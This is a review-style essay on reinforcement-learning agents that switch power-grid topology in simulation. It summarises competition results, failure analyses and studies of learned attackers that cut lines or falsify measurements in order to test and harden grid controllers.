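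Van der Sar and colleagues tested four lists on the same grid without an opponent. The table also shows how many different actions each agent used, and for PPO this number is an average over five networks.

| Actions on the list | Greedy: steps survived | Greedy: different actions used | PPO: steps survived | PPO: different actions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 178 | 100% | 90 | 85.7% | 43 |
| 133 | 100% | 65 | 87.3% | 28 |
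| 73 | 99.7% | 52 | 77.9% | 35 |
| 9 | 52.1% | 8 | 56.2% | 5 |

The greedy agent performed almost as well with a list of 73 actions as with 178, but much worse with nine. The differences among the PPO agents are less reliable, because the 73-action list did better under other training settings.

An agent that uses more of its available actions isn't necessarily better. The PPO agents that received only the line loadings lasted longer than those that received more information, yet they used about 12 different actions instead of 28. Agents trained with an opponent used about 81 and did much worse than either group when tested without one. Some of that variety probably came from agents not settling on which actions to use.

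Using a wider variety of actions may help when lines fail, since each missing line changes where the power flows. With the opponent switched on, the greedy agent used 88 different actions instead of 65, even though it survived for less than a tenth as long. Results from the 2019 competition also suggest that agents relying on very few actions are fragile. One winning agent had settled on changing just two substations. When Marot and colleagues later ran the agents on longer scenarios, it failed 11 times, while Lan and colleagues' agent, which used a more diverse set of actions, failed 5 times.

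### Twenty actions in four hours

In the best-documented long sequence, from a December test week analysed by Marot and colleagues, Baidu's agent made 20 changes during a four-hour line cut. The cut was the opponent's third attack and hit a line that supplied much of the demand in one corner of the test grid. The power moved to smaller lines leading into the same area. Some became overloaded, and others had little capacity left, so diverting too much power from one line could overload another. Demand kept rising until ten in the morning, which caused new overloads while the agent was still dealing with the old ones.

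Baidu's agent was the only one to survive the attack. If the organisers' totals count every change, this one morning accounts for about 7% of the changes the agent made in 24 test weeks.

The sequences that Marot and colleagues call superhuman do not by themselves prove that the agent planned ahead. The agent always took the shortlisted action with the lowest predicted loading, so a chain of five changes could be five separate reactions. The recovery time at each substation would have pushed it to spread those changes around the grid. Any foresight would have to come from the network, which produced the shortlists and which evolution had selected for surviving whole scenarios. Running a purely greedy agent through the same morning, with the same list of actions, would help separate planning from reaction.

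Marot and colleagues think a human could probably have handled the next attack, which defeated the agent, but they report no test with an operator. They also list the week of that attack as one of two that looked nearly impossible to finish without voltage control or load shedding, neither of which agents could use. A person might have survived the attack and still not have finished the week.

Within one test week, the agent handled a complicated emergency and then failed in what appeared to be an easier one, so its skill at finding remedies was uneven across situations.

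### Searching for whole arrangements

Some actions are valuable only in combination. *HUGO* (Lehna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2024) therefore searches for target topologies, which are arrangements of the whole grid that an agent can aim for over several steps.

Lehna and colleagues ran a greedy agent through many scenarios on the 118-substation grid and counted how often it chose to do nothing in each topology. A topology in which the agent could go a long time without acting received a high count, and they kept the 500 with the highest counts.

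The new agent uses these targets when the highest loading is between 85% and 95%. For each target, it simulates making all the necessary substation changes at once, and it looks for a target that would bring the loading below 85%. It then carries out the changes one step at a time. Above 95% it relies on a PPO network that proposes single actions, and below 80% it tries to return to the reference topology.

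| Agent | Average score | Median steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions, above 95% loading | 37.13 | 988 |
| Single actions, above 85% loading | 33.07 | 806 |
| Target topologies between 85% and 95% | 41.26 | 1,232 |

The results cover 52 test weeks with 20 random seeds each. The 1,436 and 1,160 steps mentioned earlier come from first taking the median for each week. Acting earlier with single actions made the agent worse, so the improvement must come from the targets. The search built these targets by combining actions from the existing list of 2,030, so they required no new switching actions.

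Most of the agent's 50 most-used target topologies differ from the reference topology at only one or two substations. One substation appears in 13 of them and two others appear in 11 each. Lehna and colleagues conclude that the targets are robust because they stay close to the reference topology. That may be right, but the search also favoured topologies close to the reference, because every scenario started there and the greedy agent returned to it whenever it safely could.

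Lehna and colleagues could use the search to find arrangements that a grid can safely stay in, but they could learn much less from it about which arrangements cause failures. An arrangement that led straight to a blackout would receive a low count or none at all, just like a safe one that the greedy agent had never tried.

### How much better could switching have been?

Competition scores compare agents with each other, not with the best that switching could achieve. After the 2019 competition, Marot and colleagues built an oracle, a program that is given the whole scenario in advance and computes a nearly ideal series of actions.

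1. Choose a few useful arrangements at selected substations, and a few lines to switch. They used five substations and four lines.
2. Combine these choices into whole-grid topologies. If each substation can also keep its normal arrangement, this gives 3 × 3 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2⁴ = 8,640 topologies.
3. Run every topology unchanged through the scenario and record its reward at each step.
4. Connect each topology to those that the rules allow an agent to reach in the next step.
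5. Find the path through this network with the highest total reward.

Suppose the grid starts in topology P, and an agent can reach Q only by passing through R.

| Topology | Reward at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| R | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Q | 4 | 5 | 9 |

An agent that always chooses the highest next reward stays in P for the second step, then moves to R, and earns 25 in total. The oracle moves to R one step earlier, which gives up a point but lets it reach Q in time, and it earns 27. So the value of an action can depend on a change in demand that has not happened yet.

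Marot and colleagues scaled the scores so that an agent that does nothing gets 0 and the oracle gets 100. The winning agent, by Lan and colleagues, averaged 72 over the ten test scenarios, ranging from 47 to 93. An expert system averaged 43 and once scored below zero. The oracle switched something every two or three steps, far more often than most agents.

The gap measures spare capacity, which the 2019 score rewarded. It is little evidence about survival, because the winner finished all ten scenarios. The oracle is also not a strict upper limit, because a topology outside its selection might have done better. Still, the agents' rare interventions were enough to keep the grid running but left much of the benefit of switching unused.

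### Looking inside a trained agent

Dmitruka and Freivalds trained two simpler models to copy their PPO agent so they could find out what it relied on. One was a decision tree, which selects an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the state of the grid, and the other was a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 larger trees. They tested all three on 100 unseen scenarios of up to three weeks, or 6,048 steps.

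| Agent | Matches the PPO agent's first choice | Average steps survived | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | – | 1,584 | 3 |
| PPO | – | 3,884 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 4,728 | 59 |
| Random forest | 63.3% | 4,728 | 59 |

Both copies outlasted the original PPO agent. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest this is partly because the PPO agent still chose its actions with some randomness, while the copies always choose the same action in the same state. Testing the PPO agent when it always took its most probable action would have shown how much of the gain came from removing the randomness.

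The tree can have up to 100 leaves, but one of them covers 89.6% of the training cases and always gives the same action. Most of the smaller leaves give the other common action. The forest agreed with the PPO agent much less often than the tree did, yet the forest's and tree's survival times differed by a total of only two steps over all 100 scenarios. Most of their disagreements with the PPO agent evidently made no difference to the grid. A useful comparison would have been a program that applied the two common actions whenever a line came close to its limit.

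Dmitruka and Freivalds also measured permutation importance by shuffling one input at a time and checking how much the result worsened. The PPO network depended mainly on line loadings, while the tree depended mainly on which elements were connected to which busbar. These inputs overlap because the connections help determine the loadings, so the exact rankings may be unreliable. Still, two agents can behave alike while relying on different information, which a list of their actions would not reveal.

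Usage counts can also overstate an action's importance. Van der Sar and colleagues note that some actions set a specific arrangement regardless of the current one, so choosing them again may change nothing. If the two common actions in the PPO agent's records are of this kind, many of the 4,240 selections may have left the substations unchanged. Counting only the selections that changed the arrangement would measure the actions' importance better.

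The evidence supports the conclusion that agents learn remedies for particular situations, mostly at a few substations. There is much less evidence about the actions they avoid. An agent may never choose an action because it has learned that the action is harmful, because another is slightly better, or because its designers removed the action from the list. Counting actions cannot distinguish these cases. That would require comparing the neural network's value estimates for the actions it does not take with the simulator's results for those actions, in calm states as well as stressed ones. None of these behaviour studies did that.

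## Where do trained agents fail, and do their failures reveal the grid's weak points?

In *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) collected almost 40,000 failures on the 118-substation grid from the 2022 competition, giving a record of situations that the agents could not handle.

The study compared HUGO with its predecessor, which proposes only single switching actions, and with an agent that does nothing. Each agent attempted 1,662 week-long scenarios ten times, with a different random seed each time, for a total of 16,620 runs per agent. The scenarios came from the competition's training set, so the two trained agents may have encountered some of them in training. Both trained agents still failed in about 70% of their runs.

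### Five kinds of failure

Lehna and colleagues reduced the 4,295 values that describe this grid's state just before each failure to 13 figures for the whole grid. These included the highest loading ratio, the number of lines out of service, the number of substations whose connections had changed, and the changes in demand, generation and flow since the scenario began. They then used principal component analysis to combine overlapping figures, which left six that kept 85% of the variation.

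They then grouped the failures with k-means clustering, which starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each failure to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats until the groups stop changing. Five groups fitted best. The table shows how all the runs ended, including those the agents finished.

| How the run ended | Does nothing | Single actions | HUGO |
|---|---|---|---|
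| Failure: many substations changed | 9.5% | 43.3% | 40.2% |
| Failure: lines disconnected | 55.5% | 8.2% | 8.6% |
| Failure: demand low compared with the start | 26.1% | 13.5% | 15.1% |
| Failure: line flows far above the start | 6.9% | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Failure: generation far above the start | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Finished the week | 0.9% | 29.6% | 31.0% |

The disconnected-lines cluster contained 56% of the do-nothing agent's failures, while the changed-substations cluster contained 61% of the single-action agent's failures and 58% of HUGO's.

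The cluster names describe averages, so they don't fit every failure. The do-nothing agent never changes a substation, yet 1,573 of its failures landed in the changed-substations cluster. They probably shared a lack of visible trouble with the other failures there. One step before failure, the busiest line in this cluster averaged 103% of its capacity, and on average fewer than one line was out. In the disconnected-lines cluster, the busiest line averaged 143%, and almost four lines were out.

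The time of day also affects the clusters. Every scenario starts at night, when some generators produce almost nothing, so ordinary daytime output can count as a hundredfold increase. Failures with low demand may simply have happened later in the night. Because all 13 figures describe the grid as a whole, the clusters cannot show where on the grid a failure began.

### Did switching cause the failures?

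It could have, because a grid with many split substations has fewer alternative routes and may look healthy until the next line goes out and cuts off part of it. The changed-substations cluster fits that description, with low loadings and few missing lines.

The simulator could also cause failures. Lehna and colleagues mention in their paper on HUGO that the power flow calculation sometimes finds no solution when the grid is far from its original topology, which ends the scenario. The error messages suggest that this explains little of the difference between clusters. The full alternating-current calculation found no solution in 27% of the failures with many changed substations and in 25% of those with disconnected lines. In the rest, the messages indicated that the grid had split into disconnected parts.

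However, the trained agents switch when the grid is under stress and undo their changes in calm periods, so a rearranged grid is usually a sign of recent trouble, not necessarily its cause. Failures in the changed-substations cluster also came latest, after a median of 496 steps, which left more time for changes to accumulate. Both trained agents also reconnect lines by a fixed rule, which keeps many of their failures out of the disconnected-lines cluster regardless of how they switch.

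Some failures cannot be due to the arrangement of the substations, because about 7% of the single-action agent's failures and 6% of HUGO's began with every substation in its original state. The trained agents finished about 30% of their runs, compared with less than 1% for doing nothing, so switching and reconnecting together must have prevented more failures than they caused.

A software fault probably contributed too. In 2025 Hassouna and colleagues found that Grid2Op was rejecting many switching orders because they also assigned a disconnected line to a busbar. After a line cut, an agent could lose all its prepared actions at the substations on both ends of that line, where it might need them most. Correcting the orders without retraining the networks raised the single-action agent's typical survival from 1,160 to 1,468 steps and HUGO's from 1,436 to 1,494. The 2024 failures came from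 the uncorrected versions, so some of them were probably due to this error rather than to weak points in the grid.

An agent can have other weak points of its own. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) proposes mapping them by altering the measurements an agent receives, while leaving the simulated grid unchanged, and counting how often a disturbance to each measurement coincides with a different decision. A measurement can rank high even if the corresponding part of the grid is sound.

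Showing that earlier switching caused a failure would require replaying the moments before it with and without that switching, keeping demand and line cuts the same. Liu and Tian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems*, use this kind of replay on the 14-substation grid. They took 2,860 states that followed the loss of one or two lines and ran each forward under several actions, for 22,880 runs. Any difference between runs from the same state must come from the action. But their actions were redispatching, reconnecting a line and doing nothing, so they did not measure the effect of bus splitting.

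### Predicting a failure before it happens

Lehna and colleagues also trained a separate model to recognise approaching failures. The best of the five types they tried was LightGBM, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. From a single state of the grid, the model predicted whether the grid would survive or would fail in 25, 15 or 5 minutes.

Half of the 189,563 states came from heavily loaded moments that the grid survived, and the other half was split equally among the three kinds of approaching failure. The model classified 82% of the states correctly, compared with 50% for always predicting survival. Its accuracy in distinguishing survival from failure was 87%, and it did equally well on separate scenarios from the competition's validation set.

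The model's early warnings were weaker. Five minutes before a failure, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 81%. Twenty-five minutes before a failure, it gave survival an average probability of 38%. Lehna and colleagues point out that a sudden change, such as an attack by the opponent, can bring down a grid that looked safe shortly before.

An accuracy of 87% would also be less useful in a control room, where failures are much rarer than in this balanced set of examples. Suppose one heavily loaded state in 50 leads to a failure within 25 minutes, and the model is right 87% of the time for both safe and dangerous states. In 1,000 heavily loaded states, it would catch about 17 of the 20 approaching failures and raise about 127 false alarms.

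Of the 30 inputs that helped the model most, 16 recorded how long a particular line had been overloaded. The time of day also helped, as did the identity of the agent in charge, which ranked 17th. The agent's identity matters because one agent may be able to manage a grid state in which another would fail, so the model was predicting the failure of a grid and its controller together.

### Three regions of the grid

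Lehna and colleagues averaged the importance of the inputs belonging to each line, generator and load, and found that three regions of the test grid stood out.

In one of them, a few lines and a single generator supply a group of loads. If the opponent cuts one particular line, the remaining lines overload and a cascade ends the scenario within three steps, whatever the agent does. That line was out, or about to go out, in 4,057 of the 39,635 failures. The do-nothing agent had 1,367 of these failures, the single-action agent 1,312 and HUGO 1,378, so the better agents had no visible advantage here.

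Lehna and colleagues call this a design error and suggest that agents may need to be able to shed load. The problem also limits what any score on this grid can mean. Even a perfect agent would fail every time it met the fatal cut, and it would meet the cut more often than these agents did because it would survive the other dangers for longer.

Another region is a corridor between two parts of the grid. Most of the power for one part has to pass through it, and three of the most important generators are nearby. The opponent is especially active in the last region. Of the 23 lines it may cut, ten are in the same part of the grid and five are in this region.

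The corridor is part of the grid's layout, so it would probably matter with any opponent. The region with many permitted targets may matter mostly because the organisers chose those targets. The supply to the region with the fatal line is fragile, but the region accounts for a tenth of the failures because the rules let the opponent cut that line and do not let the agent disconnect any customers.

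The opponent could cut only 23 of the grid's 186 lines. The other 163 went out only through maintenance or overloads, so a line among them whose loss is equally fatal might never appear in the records. Repeating the runs with a different list of targets would show which regions stay important. Peter and Korkali propose using contests between an agent and an opponent to screen for dangerous combinations of outages. Their opponent could attack every line of the 14-substation grid. The doubts about their survival figures also apply to this screening.

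The importance scores also don't establish what causes failures, because they measure only how much an input improved the model's predictions. An overload that often precedes a failure may be a symptom of trouble elsewhere. Simulating the loss of each line in turn, under many levels of demand, would be a more direct test and would have found the fatal line without data from 40,000 failures.

### Who knew about the weak points?

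A second model mapped these regions by learning from records of the agents' failures. The do-nothing agent, which had learned nothing, supplied 42% of those records. Lehna and colleagues did not examine the trained agents' networks, so their study cannot show whether those agents had learned anything about the same regions.

Hassouna and colleagues later built knowledge from the map into a controller by hand. One version of their 2025 agent simulates line losses before choosing among its ten best actions. They left the line already known to be fatal out of this check. Including it would have made the worst case look hopeless for every action, so the check would not have helped choose between them. With the check, the agent's average score rose from 43.84 to 44.43 and its typical survival from 1,479 to 1,566 steps.

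The alarms in the 2021 competition are a better test of whether controllers can identify danger, because agents also had to predict which of three areas the trouble would start in. Under the rules described in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), each alarm used one unit of the operator's attention, which recovered at 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of three. An alarm counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure, and an agent lost a third of the points if it named the wrong area.

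The two best agents each failed in 8 of the 24 test weeks, and seven of those weeks were the same. In five of the seven, the agents failed within 75 minutes of each other. Weak points in the grid could explain this, but so could the opponent, which struck at the same times in both agents' runs, or the switching actions that both agents had borrowed from an earlier winner.

The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four. Both were much worse at identifying where the trouble was. Marot and colleagues note this for two weeks they studied closely, and the published scores suggest the problem was general. Only one of the nine valid alarms received full marks, and the scores of the other eight fit the reduced scale for naming the wrong area. Picking one of the three areas at random would have been right about three times in nine.

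Most of these alarms came from fixed rules. The winning agent, for example, raised one when it could find no sequence of up to four actions that would relieve an overload. Marot and colleagues also tested simple alarm rules on two other agents over 24 month-long scenarios. Rules based only on current overloads and missing lines gave 14 successful warnings for an agent that did nothing and 10 for an expert system. When the rules also included simulating the loss of each line the opponent could cut, the numbers rose to 21 and 13. An example agent in Grid2Op's code, published by RTE (2023), raises its alerts in the same way. In these cases, knowledge of what might go wrong came from the simulator and a list of the opponent's targets.

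Liu and Tian's controller is different because its own neural network predicts failures. For each available action, the network estimates the line loadings, disconnections and risk of a blackout over the next five steps, and the controller takes the action that looks safest. It failed in 12.2% of 90 test runs, compared with 53.3% for doing nothing and 11.1% for a planner that used the real simulator. When Liu and Tian hid the actions from the network, it ranked them no better than chance.

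Even this network's estimates of danger were unreliable. In one example, it predicted that the busiest line would reach between 173% and 177% of its capacity under all eight available actions. Reconnecting one line actually kept the highest loading at 87%, while the other seven actions led to 176% and a cascade. The controller still chose correctly because the network had ranked the reconnection first.

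## Can an attacker be trained in the same simulator, and does a good controller help it?

An attacker can be trained in the same simulator as the controller, with little change to the set-up. The designer keeps the grid and the scenarios, lets the program cut lines instead of operating the grid, and reverses the reward. Omnes and colleagues lacked strong and varied controllers to train an opponent against, but the competitions had produced some by the following year. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained attackers against these controllers in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, and no later study appears to have tested the question as directly.

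### The same reward with the sign reversed

At each step the controller in these experiments earns

r = C − c

as long as the grid is up, and nothing after a blackout. Here c is the cost of running the grid for that step, and C is the much higher cost of a step of blackout. The attacker earns −r. When c is small compared with C, a run that lasts T steps is worth about C × T to the controller and −C × T to the attacker, so the attacker does best by ending the run as early as it can.

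The attacker observes the whole grid and may cut one line every 50 steps, or about four hours. The controller keeps operating the grid but stops learning, so for the attacker it is a fixed part of the environment, like the physics of power flow. The attacker therefore learns how the grid and this particular controller together respond to the loss of a line.

The attacker can cut about a sixth of the lines. Pan and colleagues excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout, which they did not need a trained attacker to find. The results therefore cover only cuts that a controller has some chance of surviving.

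Pan and colleagues call this a white-box attack, a term for attacks that can use the controller's internal parameters. But the attacker they describe learns only from what happens to the grid after each cut and never reads the controller's network, so the experiment cannot show whether that network contains usable information about the grid's weak points.

### What learning adds to random cuts

The table gives the average number of steps survived in each test, which used ten scenarios of up to 864 steps, or three days. Yoon and colleagues won the first competition of 2020 with the KAIST agent, and Baidu's agent won the next. Each agent ran on its own competition's version of the larger grid, so the columns are not directly comparable.

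| Who chose the cuts | KAIST agent, 14 substations | KAIST agent, 36 substations | Baidu's agent, 36 substations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cuts | 813 | 738 | 864 |
| Chance, all lines equally likely | 343 | 55 | 104 |
| Chance, favouring heavily loaded lines | 322 | 44 | 155 |
| Learned attacker | 160 | 35 | 7 |

On the larger grid, random cuts alone shortened the KAIST agent's survival time by 93%, and training the attacker added little. Runs lasted 35 steps against the learned attacker (standard error 6) and 44 when the cuts favoured loaded lines (standard error 4), a small difference given the standard errors. When Pan and colleagues repeated the comparison for another part of the paper, runs lasted 46 steps against the learned attacker and 44 with the cuts that favoured loaded lines. The learned attacker has a clearer lead in the scores, which also count operating costs, at −80.8 compared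 with −69.7.

Learning made a much bigger difference against Baidu's agent. Random cuts reduced its survival to 104 steps, while the learned attacker reduced it to 7 steps, or 35 minutes. The attacker could not make a second cut in that time, so one well-chosen cut was usually enough to make the agent fail.

Cutting lines chosen by their loading did less harm to Baidu's agent than cutting lines chosen blindly. The agent had prepared for a competition opponent that favoured lines with unusually high loads, so it may have become good at coping with such cuts. If so, the learned attacker's advantage came partly from finding cuts that the agent had less practice handling.

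Even the random cuts were harsh, coming almost six times as often as in the competition, where the opponent struck once in 288 steps. If each line stayed out for four hours, as it did in the competition, the grid had about ten minutes between the end of one outage and the start of the next. Baidu's agent must often have survived seven cuts in a competition week, but it lasted for only two or three of these more frequent ones. The large losses from random cuts therefore reflect the pace of the attacks as much as the controllers.

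In an example from Pan and colleagues on the 14-substation grid, the learned attacker cut one line and overloaded three others, while a random cut typically overloaded none. The learned attacker also clearly did better than random attacks against Baidu's agent, but nobody has shown that it did better than a simple program that tries each cut in simulation and carries out the most damaging one. That search would be short on the 36-substation grid, where there are only about ten lines to choose from.

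### Attackers against unfamiliar controllers

An attacker may have no copy of the controller it faces. Pan and colleagues therefore trained attackers against one controller and tested them against others, all on the 36-substation grid. Besides the KAIST agent, they used the Nanyang agent, which came third in the same competition, and RTE's baseline Q-learning agent. Van der Sar and colleagues describe the Nanyang agent as two agents, the second of which takes over when simulation shows that the first has no good action.

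| Attacker trained against | Steps survived: KAIST agent | Nanyang agent | Baseline agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 790 | 451 | 128 |
| KAIST agent | 18 | 98 | 27 |
| Nanyang agent | 118 | 186 | 27 |
| Baseline agent | 444 | 409 | 25 |

Pan and colleagues ran each pairing three times and kept the lowest score, so these figures lean towards the worst case.

The attacker trained against the KAIST agent cut the Nanyang agent's survival from 451 steps to 98, while the one trained against the baseline agent cut it only to 409. Pan and colleagues conclude that training against a stronger controller produces a stronger attacker. They also infer that the attacker had learned some concept of "critical lines", since attacks that only exploited one controller's weaknesses would not have worked on another. They add that keeping a controller's code secret is therefore not a sufficient defence.

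The best support for their inference is that the Nanyang agent lasted 186 steps against the attacker trained on it, but only 98 against the one trained on the KAIST agent. If the second attacker had learned to exploit only the KAIST agent's peculiar mistakes, it should have done worse than the first. Still, both agents were built for the same competition, on the same grid and without an opponent, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

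Without attacks, the KAIST agent outlasted the Nanyang agent by 339 steps, but it failed sooner against both of the stronger attackers, including the one trained specifically on the Nanyang agent. Pan and colleagues suggest that combining two agents made the Nanyang agent more robust. Simulation may also have helped the Nanyang agent, because the KAIST agent acts without testing its choices first.

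### Why would a stronger controller train a stronger attacker?

An attacker could learn more from a strong controller than from a weak one, even if the strong controller knew nothing about critical lines. A weak controller lets the grid fail so easily that the result is much the same whichever line is cut. Suppose an attacker can choose among three lines, with these average results.

| Line cut | Steps a strong controller survives | Steps a weak controller survives |
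|---|---|---|
| E | 700 | 30 |
| F | 400 | 27 |
| G | 20 | 25 |

Suppose also that survival times vary by about 50 steps from one scenario to the next. Against the strong controller, the attacker needs only a few tries to find that cutting G does the most harm. Against the weak one, it would have to try each cut about 100 times even to reduce the random error in its average to 5 steps (50 / √100), which is the whole difference between its best and worst choices. On this account, the strong controller helps the attacker by keeping the grid running long enough for the effects of a cut to show.

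The published results fit this account well. All three attackers defeated the baseline agent in 25 to 27 steps, so practice against that agent did little to show which cuts were good. The KAIST agent lasted 444 steps against the attacker trained on the baseline agent, but only 55 against random cuts in the earlier test. Even the Nanyang agent's attacker did less damage than random cuts, with the KAIST agent lasting 118 steps against it.

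Training can make an attacker worse than chance because an attacker that has learned nothing useful can still come to favour one line. If the controller copes well with losing that line, the attacker does less harm than one that varies its targets. The 444 steps have a standard error of zero, which suggests that three separately trained attackers all settled on the same ineffective behaviour.

The evidence also comes from only three controllers, which are unevenly spaced in ability. Without attacks, only the KAIST agent did clearly better than doing nothing, which scores 0. It scored 47.9, the Nanyang agent 2.7 and the baseline agent −80.5.

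Training two more attackers would help to separate the explanations, but Pan and colleagues trained neither. The first would train on a grid where the controller does nothing. If it did as much damage as the attacker trained against the KAIST agent, good control would not be needed to find the critical lines. The second would train against a greedy agent, which controls a small grid well but has learned nothing. This would show whether an attacker benefits from what a controller has learned or only from how long the controller keeps the grid running.

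An attacker can be trained without a learned controller. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Smart Grid Protection*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained several attackers to cut lines together on a 118-node grid, while a fixed procedure took the operator's role by adjusting generators and shedding load. Attackers that spread their cuts over several stages caused 21% more generation loss than attackers that made them all at once.

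Yu and colleagues then protected the nine lines that their attackers chose most often, about 5% of the total. This reduced the loss by 18% compared with no protection. By their figures, protecting an arbitrary set of nine lines, spaced evenly through the list, would have reduced it by about 12%, only about six percentage points less. The study did not include a strong controller, so it cannot show how much one would have added.

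### Retraining the controller against its attacker

Pan and colleagues also used the learned attacker to improve the KAIST agent. After the agent's ordinary training, they trained it further while the attacker, which no longer learned, kept cutting lines. For comparison, they retrained other copies against both kinds of random cuts. The table shows how many steps each version survived.

| Retrained against | No attack | Random cuts | Cuts favouring loaded lines | Learned attacker |
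|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random cuts | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Cuts favouring loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned attacker | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Retraining against the learned attacker raised the agent's survival under its attacks from 46 steps to 333. Without attacks, the retrained agent was also the only version to finish all ten scenarios, and its score rose from 41.2 to 56.3. Extra training alone is unlikely to explain these gains, since the copies trained on random cuts improved far less.

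The retrained agent coped better with random line cuts than the copies that had trained on them. It showed no sign of the narrow learning that Omnes and colleagues had feared a predictable opponent would cause. Perhaps losing a few lines causes most of the blackouts even when targets are chosen at random, so practice on those lines helps in general.

In one example, the original and retrained agents faced the same cut. Under the original agent, a line was overloaded one step later, the grid was unstable by the sixth step, and a blackout soon followed. The retrained agent distributed the load better and kept the grid running.

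Van der Sar and colleagues later found almost no benefit from training with random cuts. Pan and colleagues had started from a trained controller, and they report that starting from scratch made training difficult. Their gains also depended on the attacker and were much smaller when the cuts were random. The starting point or the type of attacker might explain why the results differ, but the two studies also used different grids and rules for the cuts.

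The 333 steps probably overstate how robust the agent had become. Let θ stand for the controller's parameters, θ′ for the attacker's, and J for the controller's expected total reward. The most robust controller is the one that achieves

max over θ of [ min over θ′ of J(θ, θ′) ]

so it does as well as possible against whichever attacker is worst for it. Retraining against a fixed attacker leaves out the inner minimum. An ideal new attacker, trained against the retrained controller, would do at least as much damage as the old one, and perhaps much more if retraining had opened up new weak points. Pan and colleagues trained no such attacker. They leave repeated rounds of attack and defence to future work, citing evidence from elsewhere in reinforcement learning that alternating between the two is slow and does not produce greater robustness.

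Even against the familiar attacker, the retrained agent lost the grid after 28 hours on average. Pan and colleagues retrained only the KAIST agent, so it is unknown whether retraining would help Baidu's agent, which was the most vulnerable to learned attacks.

### Attackers since 2021

No one appears to have replicated the result, and most later work on line cuts used opponents that follow a rule or choose at random. For example, *Advanced Proximal Policy Optimization Strategy for Resilient Cyber-Physical Power Grid Stability* (Massaoudi, Eddin and colleagues, 2024) trained a PPO agent against a randomised opponent, and Peter and Korkali used one that followed a fixed rule. *Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed attacks on machine-learning tools for power grids, and its only example of an attacker that learns by disconnecting lines was Pan and colleagues' work.

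A controller can exploit an opponent that follows a fixed rule. The L2RPN competitions resumed in 2026 with the AI4RealNet challenge. Its opponent cancels a planned attack if any line on its list for that region is already out of service. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that deliberately keeps one such line out of service in each of the grid's three regions. Over 764 practice runs, this cut attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed weeks from 679 to 706.

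Krame Kadurha and colleagues warn that an attacker free to choose another line could exploit the missing spare route. They propose attackers that adapt their timing and targets as a next step. A learned attacker would therefore be a better test of this tactic than the competition score, which rewards it.

Their controller uses optimisation and simulation, with no learned decision rule, yet it completed 189 of 208 weeks in the final test. They had also tried to train classifiers to recognise which available actions would leave the grid able to survive a later line loss. Given one action that led to survival and one that led to failure, the classifiers ranked the action that led to survival first only 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Pan and colleagues' attackers had an easier task in one respect, because they only needed to find one cut that worked.

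Tjhay and colleagues trained an attacker on the 14-substation grid to falsify the measurements that reach the controller, which was the successor to Huawei's agent. The attacker reduced the agent's survival time and total reward to less than 30% of their normal values. Random measurement errors and small distortions calculated to make the agent's preferred action look worse mostly left both above 90%.

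Part of this advantage may have come from the attacker's ability to replace readings with zero or very large numbers, while the calculated distortions had to stay small. The attacker also chose when to act, and it changed the agent's decisions far more often than either alternative did. Because it never acts on the grid itself, its success depends on how the controller reacts to false information, and it can succeed without learning which lines are critical.

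*ROAM* (October 2026) tested a learned attacker against learned defenders in the related task of moving target defence, in which the defender keeps changing the grid's settings so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. A Q-learning defender was the most vulnerable on a 14-node grid, and a PPO defender was the most vulnerable on a 57-node grid. One measure of their performance was worse by factors of 2.6 and 1.9 respectively than in tests without the trained attacker. *ROAM* attributes this to weaknesses specific to each policy, whereas Pan and colleagues emphasise weaknesses in the grid. The two defenders' different weak spots support *ROAM*'s explanation, but swapping attackers between them, as Pan and colleagues did with their controllers, would test it more directly.

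## Does learning to keep a grid running entail learning how to make it fail?

An attacker that practised against a strong controller also did well against other controllers, but that could happen even if the strong controller had learned nothing about the grid's weak points. Entailment is a stronger claim, because it requires that no agent can learn to run a grid well without also learning what an attacker would need to know.

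### The case for entailment

Suppose a controller can take action a, b or c, and that good decisions afterwards would keep the grid running for another 100, 60 or 40 steps respectively. To choose a, the controller has to find out that b and c are worse. If it does this by learning an action value for each, it also learns that c is the worst. Someone who wanted the grid to fail could then pick the action with the lowest value instead of the highest, with no further training.

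A controller that values states may be even more useful to an attacker. It can estimate the value of the grid as it would be after losing any given line i, and so rank the losses:

worst loss = the line i with the lowest V(s without i)

This can work even if the controller can't cut lines itself. If it has learned to prepare for failures, it must somehow have taken account of how bad they would be.

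*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) adds a theoretical argument. It proves that any agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it, which is a description of which variables influence which others, and how strongly. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, explains the intuition. An agent that achieves its goal despite disturbances must have learned what affects the goal, what affects those things, and so on. On a grid, survival depends on line loadings, which depend on the grid's connections and on demand, and demand depends on the weather and the time of day.

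Richens and Everitt also proved that a causal model of this kind is enough to work out the best policy for any objective that depends on the variables it covers. One such objective is the controller's own reward with the sign reversed. If both results applied to grid agents, a sufficiently robust controller would contain a model from which someone could derive attacks.

### What training leaves out

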